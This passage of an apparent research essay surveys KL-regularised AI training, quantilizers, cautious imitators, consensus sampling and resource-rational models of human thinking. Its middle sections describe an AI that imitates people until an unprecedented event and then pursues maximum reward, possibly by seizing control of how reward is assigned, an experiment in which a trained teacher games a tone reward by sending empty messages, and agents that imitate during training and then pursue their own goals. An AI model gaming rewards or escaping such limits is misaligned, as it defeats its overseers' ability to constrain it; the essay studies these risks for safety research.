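The second sum is the KL divergence from the default, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ in the training objective described earlier, so a large value now means a small penalty for departing from the default.

To solve the problem, define $p^*(x) = p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $U(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}[\ln Z + \ln p^*(x) - \ln p_0(x)]$. After substitution the $p_0$ terms cancel, and the objective becomes

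$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = p^*$. Here $p^*$ is the default reweighted by $e^{\beta U}$, which matches the earlier formula for training language models. When $\beta$ is zero, the decision-maker follows the default. As $\beta$ grows, the decision-maker settles on the action with the highest gain.

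Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use this formula to describe someone with limited resources for thinking. They assume that the resources needed to narrow down the possibilities depend only on probability, that less probable results need more, and that the amounts needed for successive steps add up. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the amount has to be logarithmic in probability. The assumptions don't fix $\beta$, which converts information into whatever the decision-maker uses, such as time or effort. In one of their examples, putting a coin, a door or a train into one of two positions takes the same number of bits, but turning the train around takes far more work.

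They also interpret $\beta$ as an amount of search. Someone who draws numbers from an urn and keeps the largest behaves roughly as the formula predicts, with $\beta$ corresponding to the number of draws. Each further draw helps less than the one before, and in their example, with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) applies the same idea to markets and treats divergence from prior beliefs as the cost of acquiring information.

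In AI training, the penalty restrains a learner that could easily search further. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyses systems that learn from an expert and are penalised for diverging from a reference policy, which may come from copying demonstrations. If the reference is uniform, the formula reduces to Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of noisy human choice.

### Borrowing a person's β

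Suppose a driver takes the main road nine days in ten and a side road on the tenth. When the side road is five minutes quicker, the driver takes it half the time. The odds of taking the side road have risen ninefold, so $e^{5\beta} = 9$ and $\beta$ is about 0.44 per minute saved. The KL divergence of the driver's new choices from the habitual ones is about 0.74 bits.

An AI chauffeur could not use the 0.44 directly unless its reward was also in minutes. The 0.74 bits does not depend on the reward's units, but it reflects how much effort five minutes was worth to the driver. A tired driver would stay closer to habit, but that would not be evidence that the side road had become more dangerous. The AI can compare a thousand routes with almost no effort. Its designers want it near the driver's habits because their instructions may have left something out, such as that the side road crosses a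 frozen lake. In that case 0.74 bits is far too much, but if the side road is harmless, the AI could take it every day, at 3.3 bits, and do no damage.

People probably keep to their habits partly because those habits have proved safe, so $\beta$ contains some human judgement about risk. But choices alone do not show how much of people's reluctance to depart from habit is caution and how much is effort. The caution also suits someone who considers a handful of options, whereas an AI that considers a million is much more likely to find one that its reward function overrates.

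Some experimental evidence suggests that the right penalty depends on the reward's errors. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares language models trained with and without the KL penalty. The penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary learned reward. With a reward model trained to be pessimistic, the models did better without the penalty, and they performed well despite moving a long way from the reference policy. The two cases differed in how the reward model was trained, while human psychology was the same in both.

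A person may not have a single $\beta$ to measure. Ortega and Braun let $\beta$ vary from one step of a decision to the next, and suggest that changes in $\beta$ between contexts may help explain why people reverse their preferences between gambles. They also prove that the same default and final choices can fit any $\beta$ if the utilities change to match. To identify $\beta$, an experimenter therefore has to know what the options are worth to the person.

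### Quantilizers

A KL limit restricts the average departure from the default, while the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restricts the largest departure. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks from these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a person and a maximiser if the base distribution is what people would do.

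A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of actions makes any action at most 100 times as probable as it is in human behaviour. The expected harm from the AI's choice is therefore at most 100 times that from a typical human choice, for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody listed. The quantilizer is also the best rule with this guarantee, because it gives the best actions the full factor of 100. A rule that made some action 200 times as probable would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action.

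Suppose one in a million human plans for repairing a power grid causes a national blackout. An AI that samples from the top 1% of human plans diverges from the human distribution by $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, and its chance of causing a blackout is at most one in 10,000. A KL limit of 6.6 bits alone would be much weaker, because it would allow an AI to cause the blackout with a probability of about 38%.

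A designer can use this to set $q$. If people cause a blackout once in a million plans and one in 10,000 is tolerable, then $q$ can be as low as 1%. The human measurement needed here is an accident rate, which has little to do with memory or planning depth. This rate is also hard to establish, because an auditor would need about three million plans without a blackout to be 95% confident that it is below one in a million.

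The guarantee weakens quickly when the AI acts more than once. Suppose the blackout needs three unusual moves in a row, each of which people make one time in 100, so the full sequence has a probability of one in a million. If each move makes up the top 1% of options at its step, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% at each step is certain to make all three. The bound on the blackout's probability has risen by a factor of $100^3$, to one, so it no longer limits the risk. Milder selection only delays this, since choosing from the better half of the options at 20 successive steps also multiplies the bound by about a million.

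If each step had a separate one-in-a-million risk, the total after three steps would be at most about three in 10,000, but there is no guarantee that harms can be divided by step. The AI could instead choose a three-step plan from the top 1% of complete plans, which keeps the maximum increase in risk at a factor of 100. It would then have to rank whole plans in advance, and a system that runs for years would need very long plans. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

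### Where the base distribution comes from

Nobody can write down the distribution of human plans, so a designer would have to learn it from data. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a language model on human text, prompting it for the plan of a good person with a given task, and keeping the best of many samples. Getting a plan in the top 1% takes about 100 samples, and 20 bits of optimisation takes about a million. The essay expresses doubt that this is worth the computation. It also argues that making the quantilizer more powerful makes it more dangerous, because very rare samples may include the output of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with unrestricted optimisers, since nobody expected quantilizers to be safer than the generative model itself.

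A very accurate model of one person creates a different problem, because it leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Suppose the model predicts with 99.9% confidence that the person will choose plan X. Even if every other plan is better than X, those plans fill only a tenth of the top 1% from which the quantilizer samples, so it picks X nine times in ten. A less accurate model offers more variety, but that variety comes from the model's uncertainty and isn't evidence that the person might do those things.

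A designer could get a distribution of one person's choices by changing the circumstances slightly, such as by reordering the options or making the room warmer, and recording how the choice changes. The distribution would depend on which changes the designer tried. The designer could instead use the plans of many people, which differ in real and measurable ways. But some of those people would be careless or dishonest, and an imperfect reward might lead an AI to rank their plans highest.

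### What a simplicity prior leaves possible

Suppose the imitator is as good as theory allows. It starts from Solomonoff's prior over policies, updates on a long record of actions by trusted people, and serves as the reference for an AI that seeks reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit then provides little protection unless it is very tight. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. Once it happens, there is a policy with an expected reward as close to the maximum as one likes, whose divergence from the imitator over its whole remaining lifetime is less than

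$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \ \text{ bits.}$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, $U$ is the utility function (which may be just the sum of rewards), $v$ is the target reward, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant.

The proof uses hypotheses like the earlier one about zeros that continue until Tuesday. Any program that models the human can be altered by adding an instruction to pursue maximum reward once $E$ has happened. The original and altered programs predict the same behaviour before $E$, so if the instruction takes 50 bits, the altered programs keep at least $2^{-50}$ of the total weight. The imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour at least that probability, and switching to it adds at most 50 bits in total to the AI's divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour continues.

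A limit per action on how far the AI may diverge from human behaviour is misleading because the allowance adds up. An average of a millionth of a bit per action sounds strict, but it allows 1,000 bits over a billion actions. The AI can imitate people faithfully until something new happens and then use the whole allowance.

As human data accumulate, the simplest unprecedented event still to come takes longer to describe, but the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The passage of time alone produces such events. For example, time step $2^{40}$ is new when it arrives and takes very few bits to specify.

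Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that high reward would be harmful in many settings, for example because the surest way to keep getting reward is to take control of how people assign it. They show that KL divergence is better than one alternative, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 1% on that distance would allow a 1% chance of something the trusted person would never do, even if the reference policy copied the person perfectly.

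If every hypothesis inside the imitator could plan only as far ahead as measurements show people can, none could contain a superhuman planner, and this proof would no longer work. But the AI can still do the searching itself. It needs only to find a simple behaviour that earns a lot of reward and that the imitator has not ruled out.

### The silent teacher

The experiment in the same paper produced such a behaviour. Cohen and colleagues trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the reference policy. The teacher earned reward when another program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. When the researchers applied a constant penalty per token (a word or part of a word) for diverging from the reference policy, the AI either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty made no difference, or faced a penalty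 so high that it never learned anything. They therefore gave it a fixed budget of divergence for each conversation, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The AI, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more of them. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent added very little.

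Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the AI was further from real teachers than from the model of them. Another language model judged the conversations and preferred the unmodified Mixtral's to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total budget halved the budget per token, but the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often.

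This was a small experiment, with three usable runs at each budget and a reward that few developers would choose. It does not confirm the argument's claim that reward-maximising policies are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. It does show that an AI can use some of its budget once to move an imitator into an unhuman pattern, then follow that pattern while using almost no more. A limit on planning depth would not have prevented this, since silence requires no planning.

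### An imitator that asks for help

An alternative is to have the imitator underestimate how likely the person is to take each action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

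Suppose three models of the invoice clerk remain plausible. In these models, the clerk pays a doubtful invoice with probability 0%, 1% and 2%, and queries it with probability 100%, 99% and 98%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability found in any of the models, so it queries 98 doubtful invoices in 100, never pays one on its own initiative, and refers the other two to the clerk.

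If the true model is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An AI's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so an AI under any finite limit cannot do it. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

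A parameter $\alpha$ determines how implausible a model must be before the imitator drops it. To keep the true model in the set with a probability of 99.9%, $\alpha$ has to be less than a thousandth of the prior weight of the person's actual policy. Under a simplicity prior, that weight depends on a fact about people, the number of bits needed to describe how the person acts. If the designer's estimate of this number is too low, the guarantee may fail, and if it is too high, the imitator asks for help more often than it needs to. Estimates of how much information a person stores might provide a rough ceiling, though the number of bits still depends on the description language.

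Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of the imitator asking for help falls towards zero. They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the agent's choices. A client leaves once the evidence that someone is choosing wrongly reaches 100 to 1. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the restaurant choices, and no client left.

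The full method is intractable, and nobody has found a faithful approximation for large models. It would also keep an AI from taking actions that no person would take, some of which may be excellent. Cohen and colleagues consider using a group of separately trained models as the plausible set, but are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the group may not cover all the serious possibilities.

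*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a practical algorithm related to this idea. The algorithm draws an answer from one of several models at random and computes the answer's probability under each model. If at least $s$ of the models are assumed to be safe, it accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. With three models and $s = 2$, an answer with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 10% has about a 3% chance of acceptance, while an answer with the same probability under all three is always accepted. After $R$ failed attempts, the algorithm declines to answer. The chance that it gives an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which models those are.

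The algorithm works well against a secret that one developer has planted in one model. It would help less with the silent teacher, because several imitators trained on similar records would probably all give some probability to the same simple behaviours in a situation none of them had seen, and the algorithm does not protect against errors that the models share. Kalai and colleagues also warn that harmless models may overlap so little that the algorithm often declines to answer, and that their guarantee covers one prompt at a time.

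A later paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), modifies the response to disagreement. When every attempt fails, the system tosses a coin to decide whether to decline or return one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts a learning agent from a cautious policy that satisfies the safety constraint under every model of the environment consistent with prior knowledge. It assumes that such a policy is available, so a designer who wanted to take the policy from human behaviour would still have to show that the behaviour was safe in that sense.

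### The case that imitation is safe

In the theorem and the experiment, the trouble comes from an AI that seeks reward and uses the imitator only as a reference. An AI that acts as the imitator predicts may be much safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter begin their defence of this view by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

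They then answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler description than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator may wrongly learn to act optimally. They reply that the imitator has to explain all its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few would be strangely cumbersome.

This is consistent with the theorem, which Cohen and Hutter also helped to prove. The proof relies on the same kind of cumbersome models, but the AI uses them differently. If the switch to reward-seeking takes 50 bits to describe, the models that contain it may have as little as $2^{-50}$ of the weight, and an AI that samples its actions from the imitator would follow them about once in $10^{15}$ lifetimes. An AI that seeks reward with a budget of 50 bits can follow them every time.

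Cohen and Hutter also reject the argument about malign hypotheses from the previous section. In the version they answer, the simulated beings pick an important world at random and broadcast what happens there. A hypothesis that picks from the same collection of worlds without the beings makes the same predictions and should be shorter. Both hypotheses need the same number of bits to locate the right observer within that world. This is a good reply to the version in which the beings pick at random, but it depends on a comparison of program lengths that nobody has carried out.

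An agent might form inside a neural network during training, imitate people until training ends, and then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter argue that training should gradually remove such an agent, because during training it only approves the output of the part that actually does the imitating, and a constant "yes" would do the same job. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive and that it becomes more complicated when the agent and the imitating part share parameters.

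Their main argument is persuasive for a single imitator in circumstances like those in its training data. It is weaker for a million copies running at many times human speed, since no record of one person's behaviour shows what such a group would do. They recommend that regulators treat imitators differently from AI systems trained to plan for the long term. Developers train many language models first to imitate people and then to earn reward, so these models belong partly to both groups, and the safety case covers only the first stage of their training.

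## Resource-rational analysis as a way to infer limits

Researchers can't observe a single step of thought, so they have to infer from behaviour how much effort thinking takes. But infinitely many mental processes could produce the same behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths narrow the possibilities by assuming that people make good use of the time, memory and attention they have. On that assumption, a person who stops thinking early does so because more thought wouldn't have been worth the effort. An experimenter who pays for correct answers knows roughly how much more thought was worth, and can use that to try to estimate the effort.

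### The method

Resource-rational analysis has five steps. The modeller starts by stating the problem a person faces and its ideal solution. Next comes a guess about the machinery: which basic operations the mind can perform, what each one costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth. The third step is mathematical. Among all the strategies $h$ that those operations allow, the modeller finds the one that maximises expected utility minus the cost of computation:

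$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big\{\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]\big\}.$$

The modeller then compares this strategy with what people do. If the two differ greatly, the last step is to revise the assumed problem or machinery and repeat the analysis. Lieder and Griffiths allow the modeller to stop after a reasonable attempt to include the known constraints, even if people still fall well short of the model.

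Resource-rational analysis compares the benefit of a strategy with what the same time and mental resources could have achieved elsewhere. People do not have to calculate the best strategy themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already solved most of the problem, and that the best strategy is often a simple rule. Such a rule suits the situations a person has met before, which may not resemble the experiment. A gap between people's behavior and the model's predictions can therefore come from an unfamiliar task as well as from a cognitive limit.

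The modeller assumes the limits in the second step, and can estimate them only by leaving a parameter free there and fitting it to the behaviour.

### A chain of adjustments

In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. People then estimated the percentage, and higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates. The usual explanation is that people start from a first guess, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

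Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, written with Griffiths and two other colleagues, asks whether it could be sensible to stop short. In the model, a person repeatedly considers a small random change to the current estimate. The person always accepts a change to a more probable value and sometimes accepts a change to a less probable one. If the new value is a quarter as probable as the old, the chance of accepting it is one in four. Statisticians use this procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from complicated distributions. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but each step takes time. The best number of steps $t$ minimises

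$$\mathbb{E}\,|x-\hat{x}_t| + \gamma t,$$

where $x$ is the true value, $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate after $t$ steps, and $\gamma$ is the price of a step in units of error. An earlier paper by Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, takes its title from the early steps that statisticians throw away because the chain still depends on where it began.

Suppose someone is forecasting when a bus will leave, and their first guess is 8 minutes off. They lose 10 points for each minute of error, and each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error on average. The first adjustment saves 20 points, the second 15, the third 11.25, and the next three about 8.4, 6.3 and 4.7. If the time each adjustment takes is worth 6 points, the forecaster should make five and accept an error of about 1.9 minutes. If that time is worth 12 points, they should stop after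 two, with an error of 4.5 minutes.

An experimenter has to run this calculation backwards, from the error to the penalty for each adjustment. A final error of 4.5 minutes fits two adjustments with a penalty of 11.25 to 15 points each. It fits equally well with one larger adjustment that removes 44% of the error and has a penalty of about 20 to 35 points. Timing the answer helps narrow this down. If the forecaster thought for one second, the penalty per second is 22.5 to 30 points under the two-step account and about 20 to 35 under the one-step account. The experimenter can therefore estimate the penalty per second much more precisely than the penalty per step.

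Lieder fitted the model to published anchoring experiments by adjusting two free parameters, the typical size of a proposed change and the penalty for each step. In one experiment, people answered 15 questions after seeing either a low or a high anchor. About 48% of the distance between the anchors remained in their estimates, and the model gave 53% with 29 adjustments. Other experiments used questions for which people supply their own anchor. For example, many people asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest start from 100 °C and work down. In these experiments, people covered 81% of the distance from their anchor to the correct answer, and the model covered the same share with 8 adjustments.

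These are good fits, but the fitted penalty for each adjustment is very unstable, because a modest difference in behaviour changes it enormously. People who had to remember an eight-letter string while estimating adjusted less, and the model set their penalty per adjustment at 4.58% of the penalty for error, compared with 0.003% for people with nothing to remember. It is hard to believe that remembering eight letters raises the penalty for a step of thought 1,500-fold. The fit gave 14 adjustments with the letters and 60 without, and late adjustments improve the estimate so little that only a tiny penalty can explain why anyone would make many of them.

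Modellers can easily reuse the algorithm elsewhere. *Pause before action* applies it in a simulation of 500 people judging whether black squares fill more than half of a grid. A resource penalty that varies this much within one kind of task is much harder to reuse.

### Setting the prices in advance

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested the model by setting the prices of time and error. Participants saw a bus timetable and the time at which a commuter reached the stop, then clicked on a timeline to predict when the commuter would get on a bus. A prediction could earn up to 100 points, which were worth a cent. Each second cost 30 points in half of the conditions, and each unit of error cost 10 points in half. The analysis measured how far 24 participants moved from their apparent starting guess towards the correct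 time.

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 10 points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs 30 points per second | 19.6% | 42.5% |

People adjusted their predictions less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, as the model predicts. In a second experiment, Lieder and colleagues first asked whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time. The average prediction was 12.06 minutes when that time was late and 10.03 when it was early, which supports the idea that people were adjusting from an anchor. But the researchers used only two levels of each penalty, and they point out that people might change their effort gradually or might just switch between a fast way of answering and a slow one.

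The percentages do not directly measure how burdensome people find thinking. The computer drew each departure at random from the times still possible after the commuter arrived, so nobody could have known it exactly. Even the best possible forecast would have been too late for buses that happened to leave early and too early for those that left late, and would have scored below 100% on this measure. Comparisons between conditions avoid this problem, but 57.8% does not show how far people stopped short of their best possible forecast.

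Participants also had motives that the points did not cover. When slow answers were penalised heavily and errors were not penalised, they could earn the most by clicking anywhere at once, but they still moved a fifth of the way to the correct answer. They apparently wanted to be right even when it earned them no points. Lieder and Griffiths report something similar for judgements about whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. In these tasks, people gather more evidence before answering than the amount that modellers calculate would earn the most points per second.

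### Deciding from one sample

*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) studies a different mental operation, sampling. For example, a driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel to the airport imagines the traffic once or several times, and more likely conditions come to mind more often. Each imagined outcome is a sample, and the driver takes the route that was better in most of them.

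The theory is meant to explain why people can look like ideal Bayesians on average but not individually. In experiments on sorting objects into two categories, the share of people choosing each category was almost exactly what an ideal learner would predict after weighing every possible rule. But the individual answers of more than 100 people to seven test items looked as if each person had picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout. Vul and colleagues ask whether using so few samples could be optimal.

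A short calculation shows why it could. Suppose one of two options is correct, and the probability that it is the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Guessing is then right 50% of the time, deciding from one sample 66.7%, from three 70%, from five 71.4%, and from unlimited samples only 75%. Suppose also that a right answer scores a point and a wrong answer loses one. If acting takes five seconds and each sample takes one, a person scores 200 points an hour with one sample per decision and 180 with three. If acting takes 20 seconds, one sample yields 57 points an hour and three yield 63, so the two extra samples become worthwhile.

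With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If wrong answers carry no penalty and sampling is slow enough, it is best to take no samples. They also tried rules that stop sampling once the evidence is strong enough, and the average number of samples hardly changed.

An experimenter who finds that people use one sample therefore learns rather little about how long a sample takes. For an action that takes one second, one sample would be best whether it took a fifth of a second or ten seconds. Raising the stakes relative to the time involved should increase the number of samples, and Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people moved towards always choosing the better option as the money on offer grew. These studies support the predicted direction but do not show how long a sample takes.

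| Study | What the researchers assume or set | What they estimate from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lieder, fits to earlier experiments | The adjustment procedure, the form of the error cost, and beliefs measured separately | The size of a proposed change and the price of a step, which together give the number of steps |
| Lieder and colleagues, bus experiment | The charges for time and error, and a straight-line relation between predictions and true times | The starting guess and the share of the distance covered |
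| Vul and colleagues | Sampling from accurate beliefs, the payoffs, and the time for a sample relative to an action | No price; the best number of samples follows from the assumptions |

### What the gaps might reveal

Brendan Fleig-Goldstein, a philosopher at Brown University, thinks that people's departures from the optimal model are some of the best evidence of how they think. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) compares these departures to wrong answers in an exam. Two students who give the same wrong answer probably copied, while two who give the same right answer may both have known it. Similarly, many different mental processes can arrive at the best answer, so agreement between people and an optimal model is weak evidence of which process people use.

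The proposed method assumes that people make the best use of their cognitive resources. Whenever people fall short of the best model, the modeller looks for a limit that the model has left out, adds it, derives a new best model, and examines the gap that remains. Similar reasoning led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted from the bodies then known, so they kept the theory and looked for another planet.

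Research on how people group objects provides the main example. An ideal learner would consider every possible grouping, but ten objects can be grouped in more than 100,000 ways. Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Danielle Navarro replaced this ideal with a particle filter, a method that tracks a limited number of groupings and updates them as each new object arrives. With a hundred groupings, the filter came close to the ideal, but a version that kept just one, drawn at random according to its probability, matched people best. It reproduced two ways in which people depart from the ideal: the order in which objects appear affects how people group them, and about 10% of people choose a grouping to which the ideal learner gives a 10% probability.

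The philosopher Thomas Icard then asked why people would keep only one grouping. In simulations with no penalty for computation, ten groupings did better than fewer. But the second grouping helped so little that keeping it would be worthwhile only if the penalty for the extra computation were less than 1% to 2% of the difference in payoff between a correct and an incorrect prediction. If people make the best use of their resources and still keep only one, the penalty must be larger than that, or at least a cent or two when a correct prediction is worth a dollar more than an incorrect one.

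A designer would want a figure like this for the cost of computation, but it is only a lower limit, and the true cost could be one cent or fifty. The figure is also specific to the simulated tasks. Fleig-Goldstein says the next step is to put the inferred costs into a model and see whether it predicts behaviour elsewhere, which nobody has yet done in this case.

A gap can also have several explanations. Icard suggests that people draw a grouping at random because the brain is noisy, and that removing the noise would take resources worth at least 2% to 3% of the same payoff difference. Lieder and Griffiths cite an argument that the noise physiologists measure in neurons is too small to explain how much people's behaviour varies. In that case, the approximations people use may produce the variation, and the 2% to 3% would be attributed to the wrong cause. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a gap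 almost never identifies its own cause, and notes that many masses and positions for Neptune would have explained the motion of Uranus. Astronomers also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and the explanation required a change to the theory of gravity.

### Why start from an optimal model

In the companion paper on learning theory, Fleig-Goldstein argues for starting with as few limits as possible, rather than assuming many and removing them one at a time, because a model with fewer limits is easier to refute. If the modeller wrongly assumes perfect memory, a hard enough task will expose the mistake. A memory limit that does not exist is harder to rule out, because people who succeed at every task tested might still fail at a harder one.

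The same asymmetry arises in curve fitting. If a line is slightly bent, enough precise measurements will reveal the bend, but no finite number can prove that a line is perfectly straight, because the bend might be too small to detect. If the line is straight, a scientist who assumes so until the data rule it out will eventually settle on the right answer, while one who insists on a bend will not. Fleig-Goldstein shows that a modeller who adds limits only when the data require them will likewise eventually reach the truth and then keep it, provided the possible sets of limits can be suitably ordered.

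This is a good reason to begin with an optimal model, though it doesn't guarantee how long the process will take. It also concerns which limits people have, rather than their sizes. Fleig-Goldstein counts one mind as more rational than another only when its limits are a proper subset of the other's. The theory therefore does not compare a mind that is short of memory with one that is short of energy. A designer choosing between a larger memory and computation that uses less energy needs that comparison.

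### Are people resource-rational?

In one of the commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objected that a method for building models can become a claim that people really are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths do describe their approach as a "methodological device" and write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

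That is a fair defence of the method as a way to generate hypotheses, but it does not help someone who wants to measure a limit. Icard's figure of 1% to 2% follows only if people weigh the benefit of a second grouping against the mental resources it uses. If people keep one grouping out of habit, a second might use no extra resources. The figure therefore depends on the claim that people make such trade-offs, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. People adjust in the right direction to penalties for time and error, but they gather too much evidence when judging moving dots.

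A limit on thinking can explain why someone adjusts a judgment too little, but it doesn't as easily explain why they would adjust it in the opposite direction from the one Bayesian reasoning seems to require. In another commentary, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues gave two examples. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier, although experience should lead them to expect the larger one to be heavier. And people who see evidence against a belief sometimes come to hold it more strongly.

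Lieder and Griffiths discuss a visual example of this kind. Vertical lines are common, so a Bayesian who is unsure of the angle of a nearly vertical line should see it as closer to vertical than it is, but people see it as further from vertical. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained this by the brain's limited capacity to represent orientations. If the brain represents common orientations more precisely than rare ones, an uncertain signal is compatible with a wider range of angles on the side away from vertical, which can push the estimate away from vertical.

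Strengthening a belief after hearing evidence against it can also be consistent with Bayes' rule. A reader who thinks a newspaper is wrong about a politician four times out of five should become more confident of the politician's honesty when the paper alleges a bribe. This explanation depends on the reader's opinion of the newspaper, not on limited memory or time, so an experimenter who inferred a cognitive limit from such a case would be mistaken. The weight illusion is still hard to explain by limited resources alone.

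### How much freedom the modeller has

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2013 that probabilistic models of the mind owed a lot of their success to researchers reporting tasks on which people did well and choosing details of the model after seeing the data. One model might assume that people always pick the most probable answer, and another that they pick answers in proportion to their probability. *One and Done* partly answers this criticism because it uses the time each sample takes and the size of the stakes to derive when each pattern should appear.

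Fleig-Goldstein points out that Sanborn and colleagues considered only models that approximate the ideal Bayesian calculation, although the best use of limited resources might be a different calculation altogether. If so, the estimate of the resources a second grouping takes would be for an operation that people never perform.

Lieder and Griffiths describe a program that automatically derives strategies for choosing between gambles whose payoffs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. For low stakes, when one outcome was much more probable than the rest, the program found a rule that nobody had described before. The rule looks only at the payoffs for the most probable outcome and takes the first gamble whose payoff is high enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this rule in the problems for which it is best. This is impressive evidence that the method can discover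 new strategies, although the program searches only among operations to which the modeller has assigned a penalty for use.

The freedom to choose those costs is a more serious worry, because almost any behaviour is optimal if the alternatives are assumed to be costly enough. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this and makes it part of the theory. If anything that impairs performance counts as a constraint, everyone is resource-rational by definition. One constraint in Fleig-Goldstein's example is using too few samples when resources for more are available, which most people would call a mistake.

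Fleig-Goldstein replies that the scientific risk then lies entirely in the claims about particular constraints, which an experimenter can check by finding the conditions under which performance breaks down. This gives the method empirical content, but it creates a problem for anyone hoping to give an AI human limits. The resulting list of constraints would mix real shortages with bad habits, and a designer might want to copy only the shortages.

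### When choices determine the cost

Researchers have much less freedom to choose a cost function if the same function has to explain a person's choices at several levels of reward. Economists have developed this idea under the name of rational inattention, in which people decide how much to find out before they act, and gathering information takes effort. In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test that requires no assumption about the mental algorithm or the shape of the cost function. The experimenter has to know the correct answer on every trial, set the rewards, and record how often people choose each action in each situation.

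The test has two conditions. People must use what they have learned well enough that they could not have earned more by replacing one action with another every time they chose it. They must also direct their attention well enough that swapping the attention they gave to different problems would not raise their total reward. At least one cost function makes the behaviour optimal if and only if both conditions hold.

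In a task with two equally likely answers, suppose someone is right 70% of the time when a correct answer earns one dollar and 80% of the time when it earns four. At one dollar, the extra 10 percentage points of accuracy would have earned an average of 10 cents per question. The person did not make the extra effort, so it must cost at least 10 cents. At four dollars, the same improvement earned 40 cents and the person did make the effort, so it costs at most 40 cents. If accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, no cost function could have explained the choices.

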